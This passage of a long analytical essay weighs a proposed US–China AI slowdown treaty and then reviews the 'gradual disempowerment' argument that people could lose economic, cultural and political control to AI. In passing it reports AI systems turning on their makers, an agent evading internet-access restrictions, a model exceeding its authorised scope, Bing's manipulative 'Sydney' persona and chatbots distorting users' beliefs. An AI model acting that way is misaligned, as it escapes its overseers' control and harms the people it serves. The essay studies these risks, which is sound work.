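The plan only postpones a singularity. Around 2040, after the pause, governments in the scenario give AI systems they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the date is mostly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the systems advise it. Without that longer wait, superintelligence would still arrive five years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

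The second-choice proposal, Plan S, is closer to a real alternative. It would ban almost all AI research for an unspecified time, until computer scientists regard such research much as biologists regard human cloning. Progress would be at least ten times slower. The reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects enforcement to require intrusive surveillance.

### Whether the deal would hold

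Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that inspections can't settle who ends up ahead. The plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would refuse. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that America should stay ahead by restricting China's supply of chips.

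Kokotajlo answers that AI threatens the country that builds it. Nuclear weapons rarely endanger their owner, but he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems built in a race would turn on their makers. He also points out that America and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly during the Second World War, although they had nearly been enemies and the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. This is a good answer to Friedman's objection only if both governments believe in the danger, because a government that doubted it would see no benefit in giving up its advantage. Kokotajlo now suggests that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since much of China's progress follows America's.

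Tom Davidson, quoted in the LessWrong review, worries that if the deal collapsed, chips would have piled up like "dry tinder" and a renewed race would go much faster than the original one. Kokotajlo speaks of ten or a hundred times as much computing power. If the world's stock of chips grew at the permitted fourfold a year, it would reach about a thousand times its original size in five years.

The proposed remedy is to make the progress reversible. Each country would hold a switch that could destroy the other's new chips, or would build its new data centres where the other could reach them without starting a war, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The reviewer adds that researchers would know more about alignment by then, which might matter more than speed. Both replies have some merit, but a government in a crisis might hesitate to destroy machines that its hospitals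 and factories depended on.

### What a slowdown would cost

Someone who dies in 2034 of a disease that a superintelligence could have cured in 2031 loses a great deal from the delay. Alexander replies that the plan is still very fast, with a cure for cancer by 2035, whereas some technology enthusiasts hope for one by 2050. He admits that if AI only produces a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter. But the plan would still burden companies, which would need permits for robots and have to pay for inspections against a danger that never came.

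The plan could also concentrate power. Two governments would control nearly all the world's advanced chips, and Alexander describes the other members as observers who don't really vote. The authors reply that secrecy is the greater danger, because a company or president could train a hidden loyalty into a model used by millions. Under their plan, each country regulates its own companies, and outsiders can see how developers trained every leading model. This openness makes abuse easier to discover, but people in a country without independent courts or elections might still be unable to stop it.

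Kapoor and Narayanan reject this whole approach. In May 2026, as in *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued for resilience (society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm) over extraordinary restrictions. For example, companies could use AI to find and repair weak points in their software before criminals exploit them, and these repairs help no matter who attacks. Restrictions meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce, and if they fail, everyone who relied on them is unprotected. With fewer developers, one flaw can also affect more people.

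This argument is persuasive about hacking and fraud, where people survive most attacks and learn from them. It is weaker for the hidden failures that Kokotajlo describes, because the first visible one might be too large to recover from. The two sides are closer on automated research, since Narayanan also wants regulators to focus on closed research loops. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish how far they have automated their research, which both sides could accept.

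### Calls, pauses and talks in 2026

The plan appeared in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman promised to match that commitment and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

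In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, it paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work when it is alarmed enough, but they were short and no rival had to match them. By 17 November OpenAI had published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

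Governments moved even less. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all G20 members, including China, endorsed non-binding principles on 2 September that advise against creating new AI regulators. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Kokotajlo thinks a real deal would involve hundreds of officials in constant contact, so a regular channel is a useful start, but neither country has agreed to any limits. Days later Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

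China has meanwhile promoted its own organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia and Brazil, but not the United States, among the founders. In the scenario, no president proposes the deal until about 2028, so the events of 2026 don't refute it. But they suggest that a serious incident can stop one company for weeks without persuading a government to slow down.

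### Kurzweil's forces under a treaty

Plan A accepts most of what Kurzweil and Good say about the causes of progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that Kurzweil also expects economic growth to speed up. In Plan A, the forces behind progress remain as strong as ever, and governments decide how much of them to use.

Vinge thought that competition would defeat any ban. The proposed agreement is meant to address this by limiting what competitors can gain. If every company has to publish its methods, a company that finds a better one can't keep the advantage for long. A government that cheats has to use the few chips it managed to hide.

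People and machines remain separate throughout, since the plan doesn't require linking brains to machines. But most people no longer work, and from 2040 they can't overrule the machines on the most dangerous decisions. Someone whose AI assistant was switched off would keep her own aims, though her income would still come from an economy that machines run.

In this future, only an agreement prevents a runaway, and inspectors can enforce it only while dangerous AI needs enormous numbers of chips. Alexander expects that number to fall as chips and methods improve. If a university's computers were enough to build dangerous AI, a secret project could be almost anywhere, and inspectors who counted every large data centre would still miss it.

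## Gradual change in which people lose control

Under Plan A, most Americans would live on a dividend from an economy that machines run. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people in that position could lose control of their societies even if no AI rebelled or suddenly became far more capable. The title refers to the loss, in small steps, of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. If they are right, slow change without a singularity can still end badly.

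Their argument starts with why large institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence matters more. Companies need workers and customers, ideas need people to pass them on, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so an institution that treats people badly enough loses something it depends on. Nobody knows how institutions would behave without this pressure, because machines have never been able to replace people in all these roles at once.

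### The economy

Household spending makes up about 70% of American output, and wages have made up about 60% for over a century. Most people can buy things because they are paid to work. If AI did the work, the money that had gone to wages would go to the owners of AI instead, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Students would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, so human skills could decline before machines had fully replaced human workers.

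Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because companies that run AI outbid them for land and energy.

Wages might give little warning of either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. This can happen in an economy with 100 workers and 900 machines, all equally productive, where every product requires some tasks that only people can do. While those tasks limit output, employers compete for workers and leave some machines idle.

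| Share of work only people can do | Total output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 20% | 500 | 5 |
| 12.5% | 800 | 8 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the human tasks occupy only 50 workers. The other 50 have to compete with machines, so the wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. The fall is unusually steep because in this economy more of one task can't make up for less of another. Still, the example shows that steady progress in AI could make wages fall suddenly, after years in which workers had good reason to think automation was helping them.

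### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and works of art that compete to spread. Some of these harm the people who adopt them, but a belief that ruins its believers usually disappears along with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, because an idea could then spread without human believers.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Researchers could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through human culture. But the example is weak evidence that such patterns could displace what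 people prefer, since Sydney did little harm and developers now usually train their chatbots not to imitate it.

People might also keep a lively culture of their own that no longer mattered much. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now reach wider audiences, although their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### The state

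Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had practical reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the tax revenue, the surveillance and much of the armed force, and it could draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow without another AI. Elections might continue while officials had less and less need to please voters.

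### How the three affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread from the economy to government and public opinion, even though a healthy government might correct the economy and public opinion might correct the government. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise fund campaigns against limits on AI.

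Fixing the problem in one part of society can also worsen it in another. If the government replaces lost wages with a dividend, people depend on the government for income. If it regulates what AI may publish, officials gain power over what people read. People can lose control without anyone planning it, because a company that wants lower costs and a lonely person who wants a companion each have their own reason to choose AI.

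These links can help institutions repair one another as well as corrupt one another. Kulveit and colleagues have therefore shown how a decline could spread, but not that it would.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a country produces 1,000 a year, of which 600 goes to wages and 400 to profits. The government taxes both at 30% and collects 300. For 15 a year, it could improve its schools and eventually raise wages by 10%, or 60. The tax on those extra wages would be 18 a year, 3 more than the improvements cost.

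Automation then triples output to 3,000. Wages fall to 150 and profits rise to 2,850. At the same tax rate the government collects 900, but only 45 of that comes from wages. The same schools would now raise wages by 15 and bring in 4.5 in tax, which is 30% of the 15 they cost. If the government instead spent that money on power lines for automated factories and profits rose by 2%, it would collect an extra 17.1.

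| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 855 |
| Treasury's yearly gain from the schools | 3 | −10.5 |
| Tax lost in a month-long general strike | 25 | 3.75 |

The strike costs the first government a twelfth of its yearly revenue, because nearly all production stops. It costs the second about 0.4%, because the automated firms keep running.

The second government can afford the schools much more easily, since they would take 1.7% of its revenue instead of 5%. It no longer has a financial reason to build them, but voters could still insist on them. Suppose, though, that it also pays out half its revenue, 450, as a dividend. People who own no shares would then have 105 in wages after tax and 450 from the government, so 81% of their income would come from the government. It could threaten to cut the payments of anyone who opposed it.

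### How far the comparison with oil goes

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence for their argument. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the rich loyal.

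*Position* (2026), which proposes a per-token tax on AI, takes the comparison too far when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman is a poor example, because child deaths there fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births between 1971 and 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year, but infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt spent oil money on welfare to stay in power.

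This explanation makes the comparison more worrying in one respect. Oil can replace taxpayers, but an oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and police, who might side with a revolt. A ruler with automated security might not have to buy anyone's consent. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers they need.

Norway is a hopeful example because it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Research on other countries has also found that those already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the political decline seen elsewhere. Today's democracies would be in a similar position when automation arrives. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs its workers, so Norway doesn't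 show what would happen if that share were 95%.

Oil also differs from AI because it stays in the ground, where a government can tax it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company runs the AI, charges local firms a tax-deductible fee and books the income abroad. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from the company, while a levy on AI revenue brings in 3.7% of output. If the profits in the example above went abroad like this, a levy raising the same share of output would bring in 111 instead of 855. With the tax on wages, the government would collect 156 in total, about half of what it collected before automation. Few countries have a leading AI company, so many governments might end up poor and reliant on a foreign firm, rather than rich enough not to depend on their citizens.

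### Property, votes and time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages could vanish but doubts that people as a whole would lose power, because the people who own the machines would still receive the income. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could make more copies until those wages fell, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critic thinks the more likely danger is that a few people end up with enormous power. If AI reliably does what its developers intend, the critic considers this about ten times more likely than everyone losing power.

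This objection narrows the claim, but people who own no shares would gain little from the owners being human. Small savers would be exposed too, because without jobs they could not earn back any savings they lost. Their property also depends on courts and police, and so on a government that would have less reason to care about them. Even large fortunes may not preserve their owners' power. English landowners were rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

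Defenders of the argument add that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend them. A president who signed whatever an AI drafted might be in a similar position. The history fits gradual disempowerment only partly, though, because Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown before later kings gave up power more peacefully.

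People would also keep their votes, and cheap AI could help them use them well. The critic suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. Such an AI might read a thousand-page bill and warn a pensioner that one clause cuts her dividend, which today only a lobbyist would notice. This would help citizens most where governments already respect elections, because advice doesn't replace the power to withhold work or taxes.

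The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-designed AI might serve them better. Whether it would depends on whose instructions it follows. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally, he would have more power than any president has now. If it served the institution as a whole, perhaps no individual could change what it did. A legislature and courts could share control of it, but they would have to arrange this while they still had enough power to insist on it.

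Slow change should give people time to see the problem and use better AI to solve it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, so stricter limits give people more reason to evade them, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. The wage example also suggests that workers have the most power to demand protection during the boom, when they see the least need for it.

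### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of this kind treat society as passive, describing how each loss of influence leads to the next but leaving out the resistance that could reverse it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

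He predicts that a sharp break may still come, but in society rather than in the technology. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change politics enough to redirect AI itself. This could happen before any machine reached human level. A backlash might stop AI development, or governments might crush the backlash and leave the existing order stronger.

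Jedlička is probably right that people would resist and that the loss of control wouldn't be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to argue that AI could help governments suppress it. Jedlička's historical cases give less reason to expect resistance to succeed, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A revolt also has a better chance while governments still need human workers and soldiers, so resistance could prevent gradual disempowerment if it came early but might achieve little later.

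### What researchers have measured

The best-known figures on jobs come from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. The gap had widened steadily since August 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

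The 19% is a relative figure. If employment in the less-exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%, and some of the missing workers might have taken other jobs. The cause is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that critics immediately challenged the original finding, although the researchers had tried to control for other economic shocks. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, notes that others have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT was not released until that November, so something else may explain part of the decline. Brookings describes this kind of research as correlating employment trends with exposure to AI, which can't by itself show what caused the trends.

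In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that reflect their values. Some users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and say when to send them, then apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

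Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the most common of the severe problems. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, and if each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 800,000 such conversations a week. Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common from late 2024 to late 2025, and users rated these conversations higher than average. That is worrying if companies train AI to please its users.

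Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't observe what users did afterwards. They don't know why the rate rose, though the people who rate conversations may have changed. Two of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study covers personal conversations, so it doesn't show how much authority companies or governments have given to AI.

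Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring that authority directly, for example by counting the major corporate decisions that AI makes or the money it spends without supervision. No broad record of either seems to exist yet. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude leads research tasks come closest, but they cover one unusual company.

Even a complete count of delegated decisions would not show whether people could take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of doing so. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations keeps most of its control if it still has staff who could do the job. If it dismisses those staff and no school trains new ones, taking the job back becomes much harder. The evidence to 2026 shows some early pressure on young workers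 and some unhealthy reliance on AI, but very little about whether people could still take back what they have delegated.

### The assumptions under attack

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt over decades, and more people to be employed directing AI. Gradual disempowerment gives those institutions a reason to adapt in ways that suit people less. Having decades to adapt helps people only if someone with power still wants to use that time on their behalf. Jobs directing AI won't protect most people unless the work requires many of them.

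Tool AI doesn't avoid the problem either. If 100 people with excellent tools can do the work of 10,000, those 100 keep their influence, while the other 9,900 lose theirs even though no machine acts on its own. Gradual disempowerment also removes the mutual dependence that Lee's argument relies on. Farrell and his colleagues describe AI as a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy. That comparison is more worrying than reassuring, because those institutions have often harmed people even while depending on them.

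The argument applies most strongly to Plan A, since that plan deliberately creates a population that lives on public payments. Vinge's plateau is the least affected, because machines that stay less able than people can't replace them.

### Slow loss and Kurzweil's future

Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, and their argument applies to change at many speeds, so "gradual" needn't mean slow by ordinary standards. They quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who in 2024 saw a 40% chance that people would cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to their extinction. By his personal estimate, a process without a sudden takeover could be over before Kurzweil's singularity.

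Competition drives the change. The falling price of computing that Kurzweil described makes machines an attractive replacement for people, and companies and governments then adopt them for fear of losing to rivals that already have. Vinge used the same pressure to explain why nobody could stop the singularity, but in this scenario it causes people to lose control even if AI never improves itself.

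In this scenario, people stay physically separate from machines, which is part of the problem because the machines' owners no longer need what people can offer. The merger with machines that Kurzweil describes might solve this by keeping people productive. But competition could also favour the merged minds that relied least on their biological part, so that part might still have to compete with the machine part within each person.

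The absence of a singularity would not protect people from gradually losing control. Scarce chips, slow institutions or increasingly difficult research would delay the loss, but would not give governments or companies a reason to serve people they no longer need. People would have to create that reason through laws, shared ownership or organised resistance while governments and companies still need their work and consent.
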